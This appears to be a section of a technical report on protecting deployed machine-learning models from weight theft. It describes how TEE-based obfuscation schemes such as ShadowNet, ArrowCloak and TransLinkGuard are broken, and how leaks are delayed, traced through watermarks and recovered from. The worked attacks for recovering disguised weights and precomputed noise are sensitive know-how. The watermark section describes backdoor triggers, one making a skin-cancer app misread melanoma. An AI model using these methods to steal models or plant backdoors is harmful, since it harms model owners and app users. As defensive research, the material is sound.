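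Undoing the disguise takes much less computation than running the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the GPU does about 16.8 million multiplications per input vector, while the TEE does about 4,096 divisions.

### Help from a public ancestor

Developers often fine-tune a public model, which an attacker can usually identify and download. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, because the private model still relies on what the public model learned.

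Against DarkneTZ, an attacker can copy the exposed layers and use the ancestor's layers in place of the hidden ones. This hybrid may answer poorly at first, but most of its weights are already right. The attacker then sends some inputs to the protected model, records its answers and trains the hybrid on them. Against ShadowNet, the attacker can compare the disguised weights with the ancestor's public weights and work out how the developer shuffled and rescaled them.

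To test how well hiding only part of a model works, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs, grouped ten of them into five families and attacked one design from each. Besides DarkneTZ and ShadowNet, they chose Serdab, which hides the first few layers; Magnitude, which hides the largest weights; and SOTER, which hides randomly chosen layers and multiplies the others by a secret number.

The experiments used three image classifiers and four sets of pictures, giving 12 cases. The attacker knew the public model from which the protected model was derived, and could query the protected model to label a set of pictures less than 1 per cent the size of the training data. The protected model returned only the predicted class, without a score.

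The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's copy. The middle column covers ResNet18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The last column gives the average over all 12 cases, relative to an attacker who had the same ancestor and queries but saw none of the private weights.

| What the TEE held | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average, relative to hiding everything |
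|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 times |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 3.92 times |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 4.03 times |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 3.91 times |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% | 3.76 times |
| Disguise factors and relu steps (ShadowNet) | 91.58% | 4.28 times |
| Everything | 19.88% | 1.00 |

On average, ShadowNet did no better than leaving the model unprotected. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95 per cent of its disguised weights.

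They then increased the hidden share until the attack did no better than against a fully hidden model. Hiding layers from the output end, as DarkneTZ does, required putting an average of 82 per cent of the model's computation in the TEE. The figures for Serdab, Magnitude and SOTER were between 90 and 96 per cent.

The results behind those averages vary widely. With AlexNet, an older image classifier, hiding the last 39 per cent of the computation was enough for two image datasets, but the other two required hiding all of it. A developer could find the right share only by attacking each model in advance.

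DarkneTZ's approach worked much better against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to identify records used in training. When an average of 16.5 per cent of the computation was hidden, attackers did no better than guessing. A developer who mainly wants to protect the people in the training data could still find the approach useful.

Hiding most of a model also gives up most of the speed that splitting it was meant to save. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. If a share $f$ of the work stays in the TEE, the running time compared with an unprotected model is roughly

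$$T = (1 - f) + 30f$$

ignoring the time to move data between the two. With $f = 0.82$, the model takes about 25 times as long.

### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers training the model on private data before splitting it. Training changes weights in every layer, so any layers the developers expose reveal some of what the model learned.

Their own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It uses a public model with unchanged weights as a backbone, adds small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby backbone layers, and trains only the slices on the private data. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into. Training starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important ones, as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the ordinary private model's.

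The slices run in the TEE and the backbone's heavy layers run on the GPU, where the attacker sees only weights that anyone could download. The attacker could still learn something from the data passing between the two, so the TEE adds random numbers $r$ to the data $h$ before sending it out. For a layer $g$ that only multiplies and adds, with no constant term,

$$g(h + r) - g(r) = g(h)$$

The GPU computes $g(h + r)$, and the TEE subtracts $g(r)$, which it or the model's provider has worked out in advance.

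On average, TEESlice needed to run only 5 per cent of the computation in the TEE. By the formula above, this would make a model about 2.4 times slower than an unprotected one. In tests on a desktop computer with an older Intel TEE, ResNet18 ran 4 to 6 times slower with TEESlice than without protection. Across the three classifiers, TEESlice was 6 to 47 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE.

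Attackers' copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. In a separate test with up to 30,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of copy. The protected models usually lost little accuracy, though ResNet18 dropped from 79.9 to 76.8 per cent on a dataset with 100 classes.

The developer has to train the model this way from the start, and the approach makes sense only if fine-tuning adds the valuable part. A company that trained a large language model from scratch would have no public backbone to expose.

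Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisGuard*, relaxed the rule that everything private stays in the TEE, after finding that keeping every fine-tuned add-on there caused too much traffic between the TEE and the rest of the machine. They keep only the add-ons that seem most useful to a thief in the TEE and run the others on the GPU. This should be faster, but it again exposes weights trained on private data, so the developer has to judge correctly which of them matter.

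### Recognising a weight vector by its direction

A table of weights is a set of columns, and each column is a vector, which has a length and a direction. Multiplying a vector by 5 changes its length but not its direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

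For example, fine-tuning might turn the public vector (3, 4) into the private vector (3.1, 3.9). The developer hides the private vector by multiplying it by 5, which gives (15.5, 19.5), and shuffling it among the other columns. An attacker who compares the result with two public vectors finds a cosine similarity of 0.9996 with (3, 4) and 0.03 with the unrelated (4, -3), so the match is obvious.

The attacker can also estimate the secret factor. The disguised vector has length 24.91 and its ancestor has length 5, which suggests a factor of about 4.98. Dividing the disguised vector by 4.98 gives about (3.11, 3.92), which is very close to the private vector. A little training can correct the remaining error.

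Real models are just as easy to match. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between two directions as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. In the language and image models they studied, fine-tuned vectors were on average 0.0006 away from their original public vectors and 0.80 away from the next closest public vector. In the two-number example, the distances are 0.0004 and 0.97.

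The ArrowMatch attack matches each disguised vector to the public vector with the closest direction, estimates its length, and then trains the resulting model on a small amount of data. The tests covered BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and the image model ViT, protected by five schemes including ShadowNet, SOTER and TransLinkGuard. ArrowMatch recovered more than 98 per cent of the matches. Its copies performed 1.67 times as well as those made through queries alone, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

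Shuffling and rescaling take the TEE little computation to undo, which made these schemes fast, but they protect the model weakly because they leave the vectors' directions unchanged. GroupCover hides the directions by mixing vectors together, but the TEE then has to do much more computation to recover each answer.

### ArrowCloak's shared mask

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak to hide directions cheaply. It disguises each private vector $w_i$ as

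$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

and then shuffles the results. The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ differ from vector to vector, but every vector in a layer gets the same mask direction, $v$. To correct the GPU's answer, the TEE works out the effect of $v$ on the input once and subtracts the right multiple of it from each output.

If each vector in the earlier example has a third number, zero, the disguised vector is (15.5, 19.5, 0). If the TEE then adds 10 times the mask (4, -3, 12), the result is (55.5, -10.5, 120). Its cosine is 0.19 with its true ancestor and 0.38 with the unrelated vector, so ArrowMatch would choose the unrelated one.

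An attacker who knew the direction of the mask could remove it by subtracting each vector's component along (4, -3, 12). Doing this to the disguised and public vectors brings the cosines back to 0.9997 and 0.03.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (August 2026) showed that an attacker can find the mask. A real layer has hundreds of disguised vectors, each containing a different amount of $v$, so the vectors vary far more along $v$ than in any other direction. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds this direction. In the three models where Liu and colleagues checked this, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of $v$.

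The attack recovered between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the matches on six combinations of model and task, without querying the protected model. The copied text and image classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. With BERT, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds. The attack assumes that the attacker has the exact public model from which the protected one was derived.

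Wang and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak would require solving learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations that underlies some modern encryption. Liu and colleagues found that the argument was backwards. Rewriting ArrowCloak to look like learning with errors doesn't make it hard to break. The argument needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Learning with errors also uses independent random numbers, whereas ArrowCloak's numbers all depend on the same private weights.

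An obvious fix is to use more mask directions, which Liu and colleagues tried with a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The last column gives the TEE's correction work as a share of the arithmetic it would do if it ran the protected layers itself.

| Mask directions | Copy agrees with original | TEE's correction work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
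| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the copy agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so the developer might as well hide those layers completely.

In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) also attacked earlier schemes and proposed a mask that changes every weight, built from a small number of secret factors to save time. They report that thieves did slightly worse against it than against a fully hidden model, and that the protected model ran 1.49 times slower than an unprotected one. Liu and colleagues recommend testing designs of this kind against attackers who try to estimate the factors, because reusing a small secret made ArrowCloak breakable.

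### Noise from a short list

Reusing a small secret can also expose models that were not derived from a public model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack on the random numbers that a TEE adds to data before sending it to the GPU.

TransLinkGuard shuffles a language model's weights so that the model works only if a trusted execution environment (TEE) shuffles the data to match. The TEE adds noise to the data to hide the shuffling order, then subtracts the noise's effect from the GPU's result. Calculating that effect for fresh noise takes as much computation as the multiplication that the TEE leaves to the GPU. In a test with Llama 3 8B, producing the first token took 187 seconds.

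A faster design prepares ten noise vectors and their effects in advance. For each calculation, the TEE mixes the ten vectors in new random proportions, and their effects mix in the same proportions. With this design, the first token took 3.6 seconds.

But the noise is always a mixture of the same ten vectors. Suppose the TEE had only one, which appears as (1, 2, 2) after shuffling. An attacker sends zeros and gets back pure noise, such as (3, 6, 6), which shows that the noise is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (5, 11, 10). This is 5 times (1, 2, 2) with an extra 1 in second place, so the attacker learns that the TEE moves the first number to second place.

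Learning ten noise vectors takes ten such samples, plus one query for each position. For Llama 3 8B, this took 14,346 queries and about six minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers. A layer of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took about 100 minutes. The recovered Llama 3 8B scored exactly the same as the original on a mathematics test. It also ran 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer needed the TEE.

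Saini and colleagues ran the attack on simulations of the protocol. They say that TransLinkGuard would need precomputed noise to handle large models at a usable speed, but they don't show that it uses any. SOTER and another scheme, TSQP, do use a fixed list of this kind to check whether someone has tampered with the GPU's work. The same weakness lets an attacker recognise the checks, pass them and alter everything else.

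A longer list of noise vectors only slows the attack in proportion to its length, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 noise vectors for Llama 3 8B. Fresh noise would stop the attack but bring back the original delay. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly describe some schemes as secure but slow and others as fast but insecure, and propose a new design meant to be both secure and fast.

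### Models that need a key

A developer can also damage a model on purpose and keep the repair secret. NNSplitter changes 275 of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet18 classifier, or about 0.002 per cent. This cuts the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. The secret is the positions and original values of the changed weights. At four bytes per number, it would take up 2.2 kilobytes, which fits easily in any TEE.

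The device still has to use the secret. If it puts the original values back into the weights on the GPU, anyone who can read the GPU's memory gets the repaired model. The TEE could instead compute a small correction, since

$$Wx = W_{\text{damaged}}\,x + (W - W_{\text{damaged}})\,x$$

and the last term involves only the changed weights. But if the attacker can see a layer's inputs and its outputs before and after the correction, they can solve for the difference and repair the model themselves.

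*MirageNet* (2026) lists NNSplitter with DarkneTZ, ShadowNet, SOTER and others, and says that attackers who see everything on the GPU must resort to copying the model through queries. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that this is wrong for DarkneTZ, ShadowNet and SOTER.

MMGuard applies the idea of a key to Android apps, so that a model copied out of its app should lose its accuracy. Its developers report protecting 37 of 43 apps. This figure measures how many apps the method works with, not how accurate a stolen model would be after retraining. As with an encrypted model, a phone's owner can also watch the genuine app make the model work. Huang and colleagues count model authorisation, which lets a model work only for approved users or apps, among the main defences for phone models. They judge the existing defences to be partial.

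### Accuracy after repair

NNSplitter's 10 per cent is the accuracy of the stolen model before any retraining. A thief who can retrain the model will care more about its accuracy afterwards. ShadowNet's disguised layers are also useless before repair, but once repaired they were as useful to an attacker as an unprotected model.

Let $A_{\text{copy}}(D)$ be the best accuracy an attacker can reach with the exposed weights and an amount of data $D$, and $A_{\text{hidden}}(D)$ the best they can reach with the same data and none of the private weights. What the exposed weights are worth to the attacker is

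$$G(D) = A_{\text{copy}}(D) - A_{\text{hidden}}(D)$$

In Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using the exposed weights made copies more accurate by about 68 percentage points with DarkneTZ and 12 with TEESlice. In four of the 12 cases, copies made using TEESlice's exposed weights were less accurate than copies made without any exposed weights.

Of these tests, the one on Magnitude is the closest to NNSplitter. Magnitude withheld 1 per cent of the weights, about 400 times the share that NNSplitter changes. An attacker who filled in the missing weights from the public ancestor and trained on fewer than 500 labelled pictures reached 89.92 per cent, so withholding a tiny share of the weights is probably not enough by itself. But this attacker knew which weights were missing, whereas NNSplitter hides their positions and picks the weights that damage the model most when changed.

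NNSplitter's developers say that it resists fine-tuning, but the result depends heavily on the attacker's method. According to Wang and colleagues, developers of earlier disguises commonly tested them by training directly from the disguised weights. An attacker who does this starts with the columns in the wrong order and has to relearn much of the model. The ArrowMatch attack restores the order first and then needs only a little training. A convincing test of NNSplitter would give the attacker the public ancestor and full knowledge of the method, and let them look for suspicious weights before retraining.

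The same caution applies to ArrowCloak with 512 mask directions. Its 48 per cent agreement comes from an attack that used no training data, so an attacker with some labelled reviews might do better.

Retraining also requires suitable examples. Someone who owns a device with a working copy can use it to label their own examples, but a thief who has only the damaged file has to find ones that are already labelled. These are easy to download for everyday objects or film reviews. They may be very hard to get for rare diseases, in which case the damaged model could stay useless to the thief for a long time.

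## Delay, tracing and recovery after a leak

Each of the main protections for deployed models fails against some attacker. Residual protection is the difference a safeguard makes to an attacker who can defeat it. One can judge it by comparing the same theft with and without the safeguard.

That difference can take four forms. Cost is the extra money, equipment and skilled work the thief needs, which CloakLM aims to increase. Delay is the extra time before the copy is usable, such as the time added by a cap on outgoing data. Detection is the added chance that someone notices the theft or later traces the copy. A limit on use is anything the thief still can't do with the copy, or can't do openly. A compiled model that runs but resists retraining imposes such a limit.

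A rich thief can often shorten the delay by paying for more people or machines. A safeguard that delays a lone criminal by three months may delay a government by only a few days, so any estimate of the protection that remains after a leak must specify the attacker.

### Broken and worthless

A published attack shows that somebody can defeat a safeguard, but the safeguard is worthless only if it makes no difference to any attacker the owner is likely to face. The 2025 physical attacks on server TEEs matter little to a provider that guards its building and worries mainly about remote intruders. ShadowNet came much closer to being worthless, at least against attackers who knew the protected model's public ancestor.

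A safeguard's value can also drop suddenly when someone automates an attack on it. Suppose a specialist spends six months working out how to defeat a safeguard, then writes a program that does it in an hour. The next thief will also need six months unless she publishes the program, in which case anyone with enough skill to install it can defeat the safeguard in an hour. The attack on ArrowCloak can run in seconds because the researchers who designed the attack had already worked out how to defeat the safeguard.

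Published extraction tools also go out of date. While building a way to watermark phone models, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tried several tools, including the one from the 2020 study of Android apps. That tool extracted only seven of 21 encrypted models. They improved it by tracing how each app handled its model, and the new version extracted 19. A safeguard can therefore regain some effectiveness as software changes, then lose it when someone updates the attack.

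### Six weeks out of four months

Delay helps most when the stolen model will soon lose its advantage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index of capabilities, that lag was about the size of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

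Suppose a thief steals a leading model on the day of its release but needs six weeks to get the copy working. Four months is about 122 days, so the thief loses 42 of them, or 34 per cent of the lead. More generally, the share lost is

$$\frac{d}{L - a}$$

where $d$ is the delay, $L$ is the usual lag of free models and $a$ is how long the stolen model had been out when the thief took it. If it had been out for two months, the same six weeks would remove about 69 per cent of the remaining lead.

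The calculation assumes that the copy is equally valuable every day until a free model matches it, and then worthless. A reseller would probably earn most at the start, when the gap is widest, so losing the first six weeks could cost more than a third of the profit. The calculation also assumes that the average lag applies to whatever the thief wants the model for. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months, which would lower the share lost to 20 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months, which would raise it to 46 per cent.

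This reasoning fails when a single use of the model is enough to cause the harm. Suppose the thief wants to use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software. A six-week delay postpones the attack but doesn't reduce the damage. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for instance to fix the flaw or arrest the thief. The hospital doesn't benefit when free models catch up, because other attackers can then find the flaw without stealing anything.

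### Replacing a leaked classifier

If the owner of a leaked classifier wants to keep its service running, training a replacement isn't enough, because attack inputs computed on one model often fool another that does the same job. In tests by Shan and colleagues, such inputs fooled the leaked image classifiers 97.2 per cent of the time and the replacements 86.6 per cent of the time. Retraining alone worked better for Google's file-type classifier, cutting the success of attacks by more than half. Collecting new training data might make the replacement differ more from the leaked model, but this can take too long; one set of 10,015 skin images took 20 years to collect.

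Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo for use after a model leaks. It trains a replacement that differs from the leaked model in a way the attacker can't predict, then rejects inputs that fit the leaked model suspiciously well.

Neo creates a new version of a model by adding unrelated pictures, made by an image generator, to each class in the training data. A model that recognises everyday objects might learn to label both trucks and stop signs as "truck". The next version would learn a different set of extra pictures. Ordinary users rarely send such pictures, so their results hardly change. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points across the four tasks tested. But the extra pictures shift the model's scores on other inputs, including adversarial ones.

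The filter runs each input through the new version $F_{\text{new}}$ and every leaked version $F_j$. It takes the label $y$ that the new version chooses and computes

$$\Delta(x) = \max_j \big[\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to that label. Suppose an attacker has adjusted a picture until the leaked model is 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong label. The new version may choose the same label with only 30 per cent confidence. The losses are 0.001 and 1.204, a difference of about 1.2. For an ordinary picture, the two versions might be 95 and 94 per cent sure, which gives a difference of 0.01. Neo rejects anything above a threshold, which it sets by measuring the differences for known harmless inputs.

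A simplified version of the problem shows why confident attacks are easier to catch. Let each model give a single score, let the loss be the squared distance from the attacker's target, and let the two models' scores always differ by $D$. An attacker who gets within a smaller distance $e$ of the target on the leaked model will be at least $D - e$ away on the new one. The difference in loss is therefore at least

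$$(D - e)^2 - e^2 = D(D - 2e)$$

If $D$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 0.05, the difference is at least 0.2. The attacker could reduce the difference to zero by stopping 0.25 short of the target, but only on the correct side. On the other side, the input would be 0.75 from the target on the new model and would probably fail. With a real network, the attacker has to guess the direction of the shift from a huge number of possibilities. Shan and colleagues prove a similar bound by treating both versions as simple linear classifiers near the attack input.

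### How many leaks Neo survived

Shan and colleagues tested Neo on ten kinds of everyday object, seven types of skin cancer, the faces of 1,283 people and a set of pictures in 1,000 classes. After one leak, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3 per cent of attack inputs made with three standard methods, while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of harmless ones. For a service with 100,000 harmless queries a day, that would be 5,000 false alarms a day. When the false alarm rate was cut to 1 per cent, the filter caught at least 98.9 per cent of attacks.

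Neo becomes less effective if the same attacker keeps breaking in, because someone with several leaked versions can compute an input that fools them all but fits each one less closely. After seven leaks, the filter caught 81 per cent of attacks on the everyday-object model. Shan and colleagues counted a service as recovered if no more than 20 per cent of attacks succeeded against the new version. By that standard, Neo survived an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the task and the attack method. If the owner tolerated no false alarms, it survived about four. Methods adapted from earlier defences survived fewer than two.

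The 20 per cent limit favours the defender, because an attacker who succeeds once in five tries can expect to get past a face-recognition check fairly soon unless the service blocks people after a rejected input.

The researchers also tried seven attacks designed to get around Neo. Some fitted their inputs less closely to the leaked models. In one, the attacker searched for inputs that would fall just below the filter's threshold. Of the inputs that fooled the new version, 37 per cent passed the filter, but fewer than 36 per cent of all inputs fooled the new version, so at most about 13 per cent did both. Other attackers altered the leaked models to create their own versions. The most successful of these attacks reduced the number of leaks Neo could survive by 1.7.

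These results are encouraging, but Neo's designers devised the attacks themselves, and they expect that someone could design better attacks, as happened with many earlier defences.

Neo also depends on the owner noticing each leak. The original training data and the extra pictures must be stored where the intruder can't reach them, because someone who had them all could reproduce the new version. In the tests, the attackers had 10 per cent of the original training data. The filter needs every leaked version on the server, so an intruder who first breaks in after six leaks gets all seven models at once. Checking inputs also slows the service. With the largest set of pictures, each check took 13 milliseconds at first and 91 after seven leaks.

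Neo would be a poor fit for models that run on phones. An app would have to deliver the new version and its filter to every user, including the attacker, who could then attack both directly.

Even when Neo works perfectly, it protects only the service that the owner still runs and does nothing about use of the stolen copy.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen copy of a model. The owner plants an unusual response in the model that appears only with a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. If a suspect app gives the planted response to most pictures with that square, it probably contains the owner's model. The owner doesn't need to see the suspect model's weights, so the test can work even if the thief has encrypted the model file.

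Developers usually add a watermark during training, but many app developers don't know how. THEMIS would let an app store add the watermark for them after they submit an app. It extracts the model, rebuilds it in a form that allows changes, adds the watermark and puts the model back in the app.

THEMIS can do this without training. For a set of pictures that carry the trigger, the model's last layer computes

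$$S = TW + b$$

where each row of $T$ contains the numbers that reach the layer for one picture, and each row of $S$ contains the resulting class scores. In each row, THEMIS swaps the scores of the correct class and the planted one, which gives $S'$. It then calculates new weights

$$W' = T^{+}(S' - b)$$

where $T^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose inverse. This gives an exact solution if there is one and the closest fit otherwise.

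Huang and colleagues tested this method on three network designs and four image datasets. The results depended on how much data the store had. When the store had neither the developer's data nor the class names, THEMIS had to make its own examples from a public collection of AI-generated images.

| Data available to the store | Marked pictures that got the planted answer | Largest loss of ordinary accuracy |
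|---|---|---|
| No class names or data | 80 to 90% | 12.76 percentage points |
| A tenth of the data | 87 to 95% | 6.68 percentage points |
| All the data | 93 to 99% | 0.87 percentage points |

An app store normally wouldn't have the developer's training data, so the figures in the top two rows are probably more realistic. Many developers would refuse to lose 12 points of accuracy to make a possible theft easier to prove.

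In a larger test, THEMIS watermarked the models of 327 out of 403 Android apps, or 81 per cent. Success meant that the apps still ran and gave the planted answers, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate they were on ordinary inputs. Most of the failures the researchers describe came from apps that resisted repackaging or used unknown methods to decrypt their models.

This kind of watermark is technically a backdoor, and the examples look risky. In a skin cancer app, the planted response was to label a melanoma as a harmless growth if the picture contained the trigger. A traffic sign app learned to misread a marked stop sign, in one version as "go straight". Anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against the app's ordinary users. A planted response that couldn't hurt anyone would be better.

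### How strong is the evidence?

Huang and colleagues propose claiming ownership if a suspect model gives the planted answer to at least 40 per cent of marked pictures. They chose this threshold by comparing 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones, and report that it was well above the clean models' results. But even if none of 100 clean models reaches the threshold, the true rate of false matches could still be about 3 per cent, since

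$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

This could matter to a store that checked thousands of apps automatically. A match should prompt further investigation before the store accuses anyone.

It is also unclear how easily a thief could remove the watermark. The watermark survived three attacks in which the thief trained a new model on the stolen model's answers. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning or pruning (removing some of the weights), because phone models normally allow neither. But THEMIS makes these models writable, and REOM can make most of them trainable. A thief who retrained the copy for a new task might well replace its last layer, where this method puts the watermark.

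Converting the model to another format can also weaken the evidence, and so can the software around the model, according to the 2026 survey of phone models by Huang and colleagues. An app might crop out the corner of the picture that contains the trigger, or replace the model's answer with "see a doctor". A watermark can survive conversion, though. In one test, THEMIS converted an app's model to the format it needed, watermarked it and converted it back, and the planted response still worked.

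A thief could add a second watermark and claim to be the original owner. Huang and colleagues say the first watermark would still be detectable. The real owner could produce an older copy with only the first watermark, while the thief's copy would have both. This argument is much easier to make if the owner deposited a dated record of the watermark with someone else before the theft.

Huang and colleagues say that only authorised app stores should be able to use THEMIS, because others could use it to add backdoors or tamper with watermarks. They also published its source code, so login checks at an app store wouldn't stop someone from running their own copy.

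### After a confirmed leak

The owner's most urgent task is to stop the theft from continuing by replacing every key and credential the intruder might have and closing the route they used. If the owner deploys a new model first, the intruder may take that one too. To replace the keys, the owner has to know which ones the intruder reached.

Replacing the model makes sense if the leak endangers a service that people still use, such as a filter for explicit pictures or malware. The owner must be able to train another version and get it to all its users.

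The owner should also warn the people who depend on the model. A clinic that knows its image classifier has leaked can ask a doctor to check more of the results, and a company that uses a leaked filter can add a second filter. But the owner first has to find out what the intruder took and who uses it, which can take weeks, as it did at Fireworks. An early warning with the uncertainties stated may be more useful than a complete one a month later.

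Searching for reuse works best when the thief sells the model or puts it in a public product. If the owner watermarked the model before the theft, an app store could run marked pictures through new apps and compare the answers with its records. The owner can't query a copy that the thief runs only on private machines.

Investigators who can examine a suspect's machine can use ZEN, a memory forensics tool from Oygenblik and colleagues, to help show which public model a program came from. Its designers tested it on an imagined licence dispute in which the suspect was YoloV10, a legitimate successor to the image model YoloV8. On ZEN's scale, the two models' code was 92 per cent similar, but their mathematical structure was only 34 per cent similar. ZEN also found names in memory that pointed to YoloV8's developer, Ultralytics.

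ZEN's comparison leaves out the values of the weights, so a match suggests that someone reused the software or the design, which may be legal. Comparing the recovered weights with the originals would give the owner better evidence that someone copied a private model. The close match in direction that helped attackers undo ShadowNet's obfuscation could also help an owner show that a retrained model came from a stolen one.

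To do any of this, an investigator needs a memory dump from the suspect's machine, which a thief is unlikely to provide. If the thief ran the stolen model in a confidential virtual machine, the encrypted memory would also give some protection against investigators, using the same technique an owner would use to guard against theft.

A lawsuit can succeed only if the owner can identify whoever has the copy, a court has jurisdiction over them, and the evidence is strong enough. These conditions are most likely to hold against a company that sells an app under its own name, which a court could order to withdraw the app and pay damages. A court could do much less about an anonymous seller, or about a foreign government that took the model for its own use. Even a successful case wouldn't remove copies held by people nobody has found.
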